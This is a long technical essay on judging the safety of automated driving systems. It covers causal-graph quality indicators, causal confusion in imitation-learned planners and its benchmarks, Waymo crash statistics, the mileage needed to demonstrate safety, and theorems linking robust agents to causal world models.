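An estimate can only be as good as the causal graph it is based on, so Koopmann and colleagues propose several indicators of a graph's quality. They calculate these for a small invented example in which heavy rain lengthens a car's braking distance. They treat one model as reality and compare it with one that an expert might have drawn, in which precipitation has different causes.

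The average causal effect is the expected criticality with the phenomenon switched on minus the expected criticality with it switched off. The relative causal effect is the first of these expected values divided by the second. In the heavy-rain example, rain raises the probability of a long braking distance from 0.4 to 0.6, so the average effect is 0.2 and the relative effect is 1.5. In the friction example above, the corresponding values would be 0.192 and 5.

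Another indicator, σ, addresses Q3. It is one minus the ratio of the expected criticality without the phenomenon to the expected criticality as observed. Koopmann and colleagues obtain 0.1416, so about 14% of the expected criticality would disappear if it never rained heavily. In the friction example, σ would be 1 − 0.048/0.084, or 0.43. A rare phenomenon can have a large effect but a small σ.

The remaining indicators address Q1 by comparing the model with reality, and a perfect match gives zero:

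| Indicator | What it compares | Value for the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| ρ₁ | How often the phenomenon occurs | 0 |
| ρ₂ | How the phenomenon depends on other variables | 0.0141 |
| ρ₃ | How strongly the other variables influence their effects | 0.0181 |

The expert's model has the right amount of heavy rain but the wrong causes for it, so ρ₁ fails to detect the error. The other two indicators detect it, but nobody has established how large they must be before a model counts as wrong. With real data, even a correct model would rarely score exactly zero, because samples vary by chance. Koopmann and colleagues present the indicators as guidance for experts and leave proper statistical tests for future research.

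These numbers come from a toy model. For the realistic hazard of friction, Koopmann and colleagues drew the graph and identified the variables to measure, but in the 2022 paper they leave the quantification to future work.

### Errors an assessor could find

A missing confounder is the most serious risk, because no amount of data on the other variables will correct for it. In the friction example, darkness might make ice more likely and also make obstacles harder to see. If the analysts left darkness out of the model, they would attribute some of the danger it causes to low friction.

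An assessor can look for this error by estimating the same effect with different adjustment sets. If rain affects the risk only through friction and speed, and drivers choose their speed by looking at the weather, then adjusting for speed should give the same ratio of 5 as adjusting for rain. A different ratio would mean the graph is wrong somewhere, perhaps because rain also reduces visibility. Koopmann and colleagues propose this kind of comparison for finding faults in simulators. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because both sets may omit the same confounder.

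The assessor can also question individual arrows. Software found an adjustment set of nine variables for the friction graph: tyre type, pressure, temperature and wet-grip rating, forward speed, planned steering and acceleration, and two measures of how much the tyres slip. The back-door criterion does not allow adjusting for effects of friction, so slip cannot be an effect of friction in this graph. But a braking wheel slips more when the road is icy. Grip and slip affect each other, and adjusting for slip could hide part of the danger. Koopmann and colleagues acknowledge that leaving time out of the graph can create such loops.

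An instrumented car can measure all nine variables, but analysing them in combination takes a great deal of data. If the analysts divide each variable into only three levels, there are 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, and they need observations with both low and normal friction for each combination that occurs in traffic. Drone recordings could not supply tyre pressures and, as Koopmann and colleagues note, may contain very little bad weather. An assessor should ask how many observations the rarest combinations have, and how the analysts handled combinations with none.

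Friction is hard to measure consistently. *Exploring pavement friction variability factors using ensemble trees and causal inference* examines two decades of friction measurements on Swiss national roads. These measurements contain a lot of unexplained variation, and the paper uses a causal framework to study how testing conditions and external factors affect them. If the testing conditions differed between wet and dry days, a manufacturer using such data could mistake their effect for a difference between roads.

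A badly chosen threshold can hide a real effect or make it look smaller. The American Meteorological Society defines heavy rain as more than 7.6 millimetres in an hour, and the German weather service as more than 10. Counting every drizzle as heavy rain would mix harmless cases with dangerous ones, as would raising the friction threshold until it included ordinary wet asphalt. The assessor can ask for the effect at several thresholds and be wary of a result that appears at only one.

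To sort situations into critical and uncritical, the analysts also need a threshold for the metric. Neurohr and colleagues report that typical thresholds for time to collision range from one to three seconds. They suggest asking experts, or a larger sample of people, to judge recorded situations, and then checking how often the metric classifies them the same way. This would show whether the metric matches people's sense of danger, which may differ from the actual risk of a crash.

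Testing the model on a well-known effect also helps. Neurohr (2023), in *Evaluating Causal Effects of SOTIF Triggering Conditions*, ran 900 simulations of a cyclist who ignores a car's right of way at a junction, and measured the deceleration the car needed to avoid a collision. Parked cars that hid the cyclist raised the required deceleration by 2.01 m/s² (a ratio of 1.82), and poor light raised it by 0.85 m/s² compared with good light (a ratio of 1.28). Heavy rain had practically no effect (a ratio of 0.99).

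Rain made no difference because the simulator did not model its effects. Neurohr concluded that the driving system had failed in the simulation and that the simulation was inadequate for testing in rain. Someone who looked only at the number might have reported that the system was robust in wet weather.

Modeling each phenomenon separately can also mislead when the phenomena interact. Schoenawa and Neurohr's *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database* describes a fatal crash from a German accident database in which 16 phenomena were present, including darkness, rain, reduced friction, dark clothing and a road user who ran a red light. Low friction may matter far more when a driver also sees the pedestrian late. In Gansch and colleagues' two-sensor example, heavy occlusion alone makes a missed detection about 4 times as likely and dense traffic alone about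 10 times, but both together make it 32 times as likely. Koopmann and colleagues leave combining models of different phenomena to later work.

Researchers also disagree about who should draw the graph. Gansch and colleagues want experts to choose the arrows, but want the probabilities to come from data because experts often estimate them poorly. For cases where nobody knows the graph, *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) derives it from data collected from the driving system, then estimates effects such as how much a vehicle on the left changes the chance of a collision.

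Deriving the graph from data can reveal links that experts have overlooked, but data often fit several graphs equally well. For example, records of light levels and missed objects show that the two vary together, and only outside knowledge rules out that the misses cause the darkness. For an approval, it seems safer to derive candidate arrows from data and require an engineer to justify each one.

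### From an effect to a safety principle

Once the analysts trust the model, they look for variables that designers can control and that strongly affect the danger. Neurohr and colleagues distinguish principles that make the phenomenon less likely, such as excluding certain weather from the ODD or taking another route, from those that weaken its effect, such as slowing down. A manufacturer could also improve the sensors, or a city could change the junction.

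In the friction case, Koopmann and colleagues choose precipitation and temperature. Manufacturers can't control the weather, but they can keep a vehicle from driving in certain conditions, so the rule in the paper prohibits driving in heavy precipitation at or below freezing.

To answer Q4, the analysts would intervene on these variables in the model and check whether low friction becomes rarer or less dangerous. The rule would probably do badly in this test because it applies only when precipitation reaches 10 millimetres an hour, or roughly ten centimetres of fresh snow, which is rare in most places. Black ice can form from light drizzle, or from frost without any rain. If a region had 1,000 hours of icy roads in a winter and only 20 of them involved precipitation that heavy, the rule would remove 2% of the danger it was meant to address.

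Koopmann and colleagues offer the rule as an illustration, so its weakness doesn't count against the method. A good causal model would let developers find the weakness before they built the rule into a car, but the friction example doesn't include that test. Neurohr and colleagues report that, in the wider project, progress on deriving and evaluating safety principles was "only theoretical" because of "effort constraints". The project therefore did not show that a rule controls a danger, which is the step that matters most to an approval authority.

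### What the vehicle inherits

Koopmann and colleagues claim that safety principles transfer the designers' causal understanding to the vehicle. In most cases, though, the vehicle receives only the designers' conclusion. How much more it receives depends on the form in which the designers implement the principle.

| Form of the principle | What the vehicle contains | Black ice under a clear sky | Heavy freezing rain on a well-salted road |
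|---|---|---|---|
| ODD limit | Thresholds for precipitation and temperature | It drives on as usual | It stops operating |
| Rule-based safety layer | A formula linking grip, speed and stopping distance | It slows down if its grip estimate is right | It drives at a speed that suits the grip |
| Training objective | Whatever the network has learned | Depends on the training | Depends on the training |

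With an ODD limit, only the engineers understand the hazard. If the manufacturer fits studded winter tyres, its engineers can use the causal model to work out whether the limit is still necessary, but the vehicle will keep applying the old thresholds until someone changes them. Applying them may be perfectly safe, and an assessor can easily check such a limit, but it would be a stretch to say that the vehicle has inherited the engineers' understanding.

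A safety layer can also estimate the coefficient of friction, μ, and allow only speeds from which the car can stop within the distance it can see, d. If we ignore reaction time, the highest permitted speed on a level road is √(2 × μ × 9.8 × d). With 40 metres of clear road, the limit is about 64 km/h when μ is 0.4 and 32 km/h when it is 0.1.

This formula is a small causal model because it correctly predicts how the stopping distance will change if the layer changes the speed. It works on ice, oil or wet leaves, including combinations the designers never considered. The claim about inheritance is partly true here. However, the formula does not represent why the road is slippery. A layer that estimates grip from wheel behaviour cannot predict ice on a bridge ahead, whereas a driver who knows that bridges freeze first would slow down before reaching the bridge.

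A training objective is the least certain way to pass on what the designers know. They could penalise a network in simulation whenever the brake threat number gets too high, and hope that it learns to judge grip. If it did, its understanding might cover more than a formula does. But the penalty only marks a manoeuvre as dangerous, and the network may learn to avoid the penalty in some other way, such as driving slowly whenever the scene looks white. In a simulator like Neurohr's, where rain had no effect, a network trained to keep the required deceleration low would not learn to slow down in the rain, however well its designers understood wet roads.

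## How learned driving systems pick up correlations in place of causes

Most end-to-end driving systems learn at least partly by imitating recorded human driving. In the simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network learns only from the recordings and never drives during training. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian, nothing in the recordings marks the pedestrian as the cause, so the network may rely on another signal that accompanies the braking but does not cause it. Researchers call this error causal confusion.

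Research on causal confusion provides some of the evidence missing from Koopmann and colleagues' remark about machine learning, though most of that research is about imitation learning rather than machine learning in general.

### Good scores and bad driving

Suppose a driver starts braking in one frame of a 100-frame recording and releases the brake in a later one. In the other 98 frames, the right action is the same as in the frame before, so a network that always repeats the previous action scores 98%. When the network is tested on the recording, the previous action is the human's, so the network appears only to brake one frame late. On the road, the previous action is the network's own, so a network that is not already braking never starts to brake.

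The network can do this even when the previous action isn't an input, because it can infer that action from the car's speed or from two successive camera images.

Open-loop evaluation compares the network's choice with the human driver's in each recorded frame, then moves to the next frame regardless of what the network chose. In closed-loop evaluation, the network drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what it sees next. Small errors can then lead the car into situations that are not in the recordings. In those situations, a signal that only accompanied the right action may stop doing so, while a pedestrian in the road is still a reason to brake.

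### The early experiments

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network is trained to imitate a driver using a camera whose view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, which works on recordings but fails on the road, because the light only comes on after braking has begun. If engineers cover the dashboard, the network has to learn from the road ahead.

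This example was an illustration, and de Haan and colleagues ran their actual tests on simple control tasks and Atari video games. In Pong, for example, they displayed the previous action as a number on the screen. A network that could see the number predicted an expert's moves better than one that could not, but it played worse.

They also cite another group's driving results from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A network that received the car's past positions matched held-out recordings better than one that did not. When the two networks drove, the one that received past positions covered about half the distance of the other (145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

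Codevilla, López and colleagues found a similar problem in CARLA, a driving simulator (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). In their NoCrash test, a car has to reach its destination within a time limit and without a collision. Their best network succeeded in 97% of runs on empty streets in the town where it had trained, but only 24% in dense traffic in a new town with new weather.

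Some of the cars stopped, for instance at a red light, and never restarted. In the training data, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary in the next frame, so the network had linked low speed with not accelerating. Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of runs that failed because of this "inertia problem" rose with the amount of data. Most of their best results came from networks trained on only 10 hours.

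They also trained the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. In dense traffic, the success rate varied by up to 42%. One version crashed more often, while another tended to stop for no reason. Retraining can therefore change how a network drives even if the manufacturer hasn't changed the data.

In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) measured how much imitators copy past actions in six simulated robot tasks. They trained a small network to predict a robot's next action from its previous nine. In all six tasks, the imitators were more predictable than the experts they had learned from. For a one-legged hopping robot, the prediction error was 0.0011 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert.

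Wen and colleagues then removed most of the information about the previous action from the hopping robot's network. Its error in predicting the expert's actions rose roughly tenfold, but its reward in the task more than doubled, from 293 to 683, compared with 1,780 for the expert. Anyone choosing between the two networks by their fit to recorded data would therefore have picked the network that performed worse at the task.

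*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) examined planners tested on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings. The car drives straight in 73.9% of the data. A small network that received only the car's own motion and a navigation command predicted the human driver's path with an average error of 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 metres for VAD, a full planner that uses camera images.

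Li and colleagues next gave VAD blank images. It could no longer detect anything, but its average error rose only to 0.46 metres. When they left the images intact and set the speed input to zero, the error rose to 6.16 metres. The second result is weaker evidence of confusion, since any planner would go wrong if its input falsely indicated that the car had stopped. The blank-image result is more worrying, because a careful driver who suddenly couldn't see would brake.

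### What current benchmarks reveal

NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, leaves out the easiest scenes. A planner receives one real moment of traffic and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then replays the other vehicles' recorded movements and scores the path for collisions, progress and staying on the road. Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop and has 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, which include situations such as another car cutting in.

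Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tested whether a planner needs information about current traffic to do well on these benchmarks. They replaced its camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. This information could show the road layout and how busy the place usually was, but not which cars or pedestrians were there at the moment or whether the light was red. They also used RealEngine, a simulator that can add road users to real scenes.

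| Test | With cameras | With memory only |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score | 93.7 | 91.1 |
| RealEngine score, open-loop | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine score, closed-loop | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| RealEngine score, with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 |
| Bench2Drive routes completed without an infraction | 30.5% | 9.5% |

The planner without cameras did well on NAVSIM partly because the human driver had often begun to brake before the test started. The planner could detect this from the car's speed and acceleration, so it only had to continue braking. A high NAVSIM score is therefore poor evidence that the planner with cameras responds to traffic, though these results don't show that it ignores traffic.

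A closed-loop test can have the same weakness. Löwens and colleagues found a gap of only about four points (36.4 with cameras, 32.2 with memory) on a set of mostly straight routes in another simulator, HUGSIM. A test has to include situations in which a car that doesn't react will fail.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores across benchmarks. Distance from the human's path did not reliably predict closed-loop performance (a rank correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, where −1 would be perfect). NAVSIM scores predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems.

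The memory-only planner would be an exception, because its NAVSIM score falls within the range of those eight systems but its Bench2Drive driving score of 34.7 is well below their lowest, 45.8. NAVSIM may rank planners fairly well when they all use their cameras, but it can't be relied on to identify one that doesn't.

Closed-loop driving has improved a great deal. In the results Wang and colleagues collected, the success rate on Bench2Drive ranges from 15% for an older planner to 71% for the best recent one. But *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a large gap between open-loop and closed-loop results for planners that generate paths with diffusion and similar methods, now the most common kind.

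### Reinforcement learning in simulation

Reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards and penalties, discourages a network from only repeating its previous action, because doing so will eventually cause a collision and lose reward. *RAD* (2025) trained a planner this way in realistic reconstructions of streets and reports a third of the collision rate of imitation-based planners. It kept imitation as part of the training so that the car would still drive like a human.

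The lower collision rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from reducing causal confusion, because the network also practised recovering from its own mistakes. That practice would help even a network that had never relied on a misleading signal. Reinforcement learning cannot correct an association that also holds in the simulator.

Simulation also takes a lot of computation. In *AXE* (2026), an entry in a driving competition, the simulator runs at ten steps a second, but the network interacts with it only twice a second, partly so that fewer images have to be rendered. At 50 km/h, a car travels about seven metres between decisions.

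*DriveZero* (2026) uses no human driving examples. One network learns to drive by reinforcement learning and outscores the recorded human drivers on the nuPlan benchmark. A second network, which has only cameras, then learns to imitate the first, so causal confusion could return. This camera-only planner achieved leading results on NAVSIM and HUGSIM, but these are weaker evidence that it reacts to traffic, given the memory-only planner's scores.

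A student model can learn false correlations when the expert it imitates knows more than it does. Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out in *LEAD* that the automated experts used in CARLA react to road users the student cannot see. If the expert brakes for a cyclist hidden behind a van, the student sees the braking but not the cyclist, and may link the braking to something else in the image. Nguyen and colleagues restricted what the expert could know, among other changes, and achieved the best closed-loop results in CARLA at the time.

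### Models that predict future scenes

Some developers train a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop if the car takes a given action. The driving network can then practise in the predicted scenes. This helps with causal confusion only if the predictions depend on the action. *Does the Action Matter?* (2026) warns that a world model can continue the motion it has observed without relying on the action, which is another form of the copying problem. The paper proposes changing the action input to see whether the prediction changes.

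*SafeDriveVLA* (2026) includes a check of this kind, in which the model received the true actions, zeros, or actions with left and right swapped. Its predictions were closest to the real outcome when it received the true actions. This shows that the model uses the action, but not that it correctly predicts the effects of unusual actions.

Counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had acted differently, are harder still. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two world models on such questions in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, and the models' direct predictions did not match the correct answers. The models used what happened before the action but not what the recording showed afterwards, such as a van pulling out, so they could predict a future that was plausible but did not fit that particular drive.

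Developers report better driving after training in world models. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports fewer collisions and more completed scenarios across 1,000 simulated test scenes. *CausalDrive* (2026) exposed a planner to simulated crashes and reports that it scored 94.7 on NAVSIM for keeping a safe time to collision. But the memory-only planner scored 95.3 on the same measure, so this result is little evidence of causal knowledge.

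### Remedies and their costs

De Haan and colleagues proposed a remedy called targeted intervention, which starts with a network that can act while ignoring any chosen set of its inputs. Engineers run the network with different inputs ignored and keep the inputs that lead to good results. On two simple tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trials. The method needs inputs that separate causes from irrelevant details, and camera pixels do not separate them. It also requires letting flawed versions drive, so using it on a car requires a simulator or a closed track.

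Engineers can instead let the network drive and ask an expert what to do in the situations it gets into. The expert's answers provide examples that ordinary recordings lack, such as what to do when the car should already have braked. In the hopping task of Wen and colleagues, 100 queries to the expert raised the reward from 293 to 978, and 1,000 queries raised it to 1,120. But the expert's time is costly, and a human driver cannot safely enter every dangerous situation that a half-trained network creates.

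Balancing the data takes less work. In the example with 100 frames, engineers could give a weight of 49 to each of the two frames where the action changes, and a weight of 1 to the rest. A network that always repeats the previous action would then score only 50%. But braking would begin far more often in the balanced data than on real roads, so a network trained on it might learn to brake too readily. Engineers also have to know which rare moments to emphasise, so balancing does little about a shortcut they haven't noticed.

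Masking hides a suspect input during training. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes a system that hid the car's past positions in half of its training examples. Masking past observations can also remove information about how fast other cars are moving, which a single image doesn't show. Wen and colleagues found that randomly masking past observations gave worse results than ordinary imitation in five of their six tasks.

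Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image, which encouraged it to pick up visual cues such as traffic lights and free space. In the new town, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to restart.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, built an approximation of Pearl's adjustment formula into a smaller version of VAD. On nuScenes, the collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.44% to 0.11%, but success on Bench2Drive rose only from 14.2% to 19.4%, or from about 31 routes to 43. When they set the speed input to zero, the modified network's average error was 4.80 metres, compared with 6.94 for the original. Each network's error was still about nine times its normal level, so the modified network still depended heavily on its speed input.

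The method also requires training the network from scratch, and the quality of the adjustment depends on the choice of confounders. Tang and colleagues represent the confounders by grouping the internal features of an already trained network, which doesn't ensure that the groups meet the back-door criterion. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) criticises such methods for lacking an outside standard of what counts as a cause. It uses physical geometry as that standard and checks a finished planner without retraining it.

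Researchers disagree about whether causal confusion explains these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that one earlier work attributed them to the network's own actions leading it into unfamiliar situations. On that view, engineers need data from those situations more than a causal model. The same paper calls the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation and observes that each known form has needed its own fix, apart from the resource-intensive option of asking an expert.

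### Signs for an assessor

An assessor who cannot inspect a network's reasoning can still look for signs of causal confusion in the manufacturer's results.

| Sign | What to ask for | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The system scores well on recorded data but drives badly in closed loop | Both scores for the same software version, with routes that require it to react | The simulator or steering control is inaccurate, or the car is too cautious |
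| The system drives worse when engineers add an input | Closed-loop results with and without the input | The new input is unreliable, or the network needs more training |
| The vehicle's actions follow its own past | A comparison with human drivers on the same routes, and a count of failures to restart | The car is driving smoothly |

None of these signs is conclusive. SafeDrive, one of the planners that Wang and colleagues compared, had the best collision score on NAVSIM and ranked third there overall, but it ranked fifth on Bench2Drive, where it lost points for driving too slowly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that recorded-data scores can penalise a good path because the human driver chose a different one, and it recommends using both kinds of test.

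Checking for the second sign usually requires the manufacturer's cooperation, because someone has to retrain the network without the input. A manufacturer could also test its training method by deliberately planting a shortcut in the data. *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) adds icons to camera images that reveal the expert's action, like the dashboard light, and measures how well the resulting network drives. A good result shows that the method resists this shortcut, but the network in the car may have learned others.

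More direct evidence comes from changing the scene, for instance by removing road users who should not affect the model's driving. A model's stated reasons do not establish whether it has learned causes or correlations either, since *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) warns that driving models that state their reasons may rely on shortcuts in language.

The assessor should also check when each test begins. If the car is already slowing down for a red light at the start, the driving system can tell from the car's motion what to do next. Starting the test earlier, while the car is at a steady speed and the light is still green, removes this clue.

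## Whether a good driving record is enough for approval

Koopmann and colleagues hold that driving systems without causal understanding are unsafe. The main challenge to this view is that such a system could still have a good driving record. A learned system can brake at the right moments for the wrong reasons, but if its fleet has far fewer crashes than human drivers over hundreds of millions of miles, an authority might wonder why the reasons matter.

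### The case for judging behaviour alone

Authorities license people to drive without establishing how well they understand traffic. *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report by the intergovernmental International Transport Forum, describes three parts of licensing: a check of physical fitness, a knowledge test and a practical test. The knowledge test covers the rules, and a learner can pass it with only a vague idea of why tyres lose grip on ice. The authority then trusts that someone who drove well in the practical test is safe enough.

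The comparison with human drivers has limits. An examiner can infer a lot from a short drive because people have much in common. A learner who stops for a child in a coat will almost certainly stop for a child in a dinosaur costume, but a neural network might not. A flaw in a network is also present in every car that runs it, whereas one person's misunderstanding affects only one car.

Rules that favour one technology could also do harm. If authorities required an internal causal model, they would have to reject a system that drove better without one. Jonathan Adkins, chief executive of the state highway safety association GHSA, makes a related complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, objecting that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

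### What the crash figures show

Waymo has by far the largest published record. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts and intervals in this table are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, using the company's own statistical method (exact Poisson intervals).

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate per million miles |
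|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 |

The human rates come from police reports about passenger vehicles in the same cities, excluding freeways. Waymo weights these rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo counts its own crashes regardless of fault.

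These comparisons are the company's own, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police (IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026)). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The Waymo rate is based on 64 crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). Applying the Poisson method used in the table to that count gives a 95% interval of about 1.0 to 1.6 crashes per million miles. The reduction in injury crashes was 81% (Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show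 lower crash rates* (2026)), almost exactly what Waymo reports.

The study compared about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

These figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes than the average driver on the streets where they operate. If the figures are right, about three extra injury crashes happen for every million miles that people drive instead of Waymo. An authority would need a very good reason to refuse such a system on the ground that nobody could explain its network.

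However, the average for human drivers includes drunk and exhausted people, while the approval rules compare an ADS with a competent and careful driver. ITF adds that human-driven cars vary widely in age, condition and safety equipment, whereas robotaxi fleets are new and uniform. So some of the difference in safety records may come from the cars rather than the driving.

An average can also hide a shift in risk from one group to another. ITF gives the example of a technology that prevents most deaths among reckless young men but puts careful drivers in more danger. Waymo's record is reassuring for pedestrians and cyclists, with 93% and 86% fewer injury crashes respectively, but these figures do not separate children from adults.

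The reduction is smallest for rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. ITF warns that the law often blames the human driver who hits an automated vehicle from behind, even if the automated vehicle braked unexpectedly. Counting crashes regardless of fault includes such cases but does not show how often the ADS contributed to them.

There is much less evidence about every other company. The insurers' researchers could not calculate rates for Cruise or Zoox because they lacked mileage figures.

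### How many miles a record needs

Deaths are the most important outcome, and they are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far an automated fleet must drive to show that it causes no more deaths than human drivers do. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

If a fleet has this death rate, r, the probability that it drives n miles without a death is about e^(−rn). To have 95% confidence that the fleet's rate is no worse, that probability must fall to 5%:

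n = ln(20) / r = 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A single death during those miles raises the requirement to about 435 million. Even a system with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance.

ITF cited totals of one to three million miles per company when it wrote that there was too little automated driving for a comparison. Waymo has since driven about a hundred times as far, so the objection no longer holds for injuries. Its total is now close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but this does not settle the question of deaths, because Waymo's comparison groups deaths with serious injuries and the national death rate includes motorways and country roads.

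An assessor could use serious injuries instead of deaths. Human drivers have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles, so a fleet would need only about 14 million miles without one. But this assumes that a similar proportion of serious crashes are fatal for an ADS and for human drivers. An ADS that rarely crashes but fails to brake when it does could cause few serious injuries and many deaths. To judge whether this is likely, the assessor has to know what causes the ADS's crashes.

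### When the count starts again

Kalra and Paddock's calculation assumes that the death rate stays the same. After a major software change, that rate may differ from the one in the earlier miles, which a different version drove. Quartz (2026) put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March, so the fleet drove roughly 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, a new version would need about 16 months to complete 275 million miles, and Waymo would probably have replaced it by then.

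Smaller companies cannot realistically do this. A fleet of 105 cars, the size of Zoox's demonstration fleet, would need 52 years if each car drove 50,000 miles a year. Completing the 50,000 driverless test miles that California requires shows very little about a system's crash rate. A system with the same injury crash rate as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have an 83% chance of completing those miles without an injury crash.

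Moving to a new city raises the same problem. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none.

A driving record also provides little evidence about conditions the cars have rarely met. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and Quartz notes that the cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. If a fleet has crossed frozen bridges 300 times without skidding, the true chance of a skid could still be as high as 1% per crossing, at 95% confidence. Driving hundreds of millions of miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles would not improve that estimate.

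Failures after a change may also come in clusters. If an update makes a network miss one type of road barrier, every car in the fleet has that weakness on the same day. ITF points out that a calculation that assumes failures are random and independent is unlikely to predict such clusters.

A manufacturer does not always need a new driving record when it updates the system or enters a new city. It might argue that the update changed only the passenger display, or that junctions in the new city resemble those in the old one in every way that affects the system. Either argument could justify relying on the existing record, but both are claims about what influences the car's behaviour. A manufacturer therefore needs causal knowledge to apply a driving record to a different system or different conditions.

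An authority has to decide whether to approve a new type before it goes on sale, when it has no large fleet yet, so any long driving record must come from other versions or other places. Even Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation and relies on a safety case to decide whether its system is ready.

### What robust behaviour implies

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal.

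In their setting, the agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives a score. Interventions then change the environment. Each intervention sets a variable to a value or shifts its values, regardless of the other variables. A change can also be a mixture of interventions, each with a given probability. The agent knows which change has occurred and must respond without retraining. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible expected score.

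Suppose someone knows how the environment determines the score and can see what the agent decides after every possible change. If the agent's regret is always zero, they can reconstruct the complete causal model of everything that affects the score, including variables the agent cannot observe. If the regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to choose well after any such change.

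The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. The following example is adapted from Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. A car approaches a bend outside its sensors' view and can slow down or keep its speed. It scores 1 if it slows down for ice or keeps its speed on a clear road, and 0 otherwise.

A researcher sets the temperature below freezing, where the chance of ice is an unknown number, p. The researcher then adds a probability of 1 − q that salt has removed any ice, so the chance of ice becomes q × p. Slowing down now scores q × p on average and keeping speed scores 1 − q × p, so the best choice changes when q × p is 0.5. If the car switches at q = 5/7, p must be 0.7.

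The researcher next sets the temperature above freezing and repeats the technique, mixing in artificial ice. Suppose the switching point shows that the natural chance of ice is now 0.1. Because the researcher set the temperature from outside, the drop from 0.7 to 0.1 shows that temperature affects ice. We can infer this causal fact from the car's choices, and a car without the information could not switch at the right point every time.

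### Whether driving fits the theorem

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not influence the variables on which success depends. Driving constantly violates this assumption. When a car brakes, it changes its distance from the car behind and may cause that driver to brake too. The assumption fits a pedestrian detector much better, because classifying an object does not change what it is.

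Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, and expected that later work could drop it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves a version of the result for agents that affect their surroundings. Their earlier workshop paper gives an automated car as an example, since it takes up space in a lane and influences other drivers.

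The workshop version makes nine assumptions of its own. One is that whoever reconstructs the model already knows the direct effects of the agent's action. For braking, these could include how the driver behind responds, which is one of the hardest things to predict in traffic. The workshop version also assumes access to the best possible decision under every change, which no real car provides.

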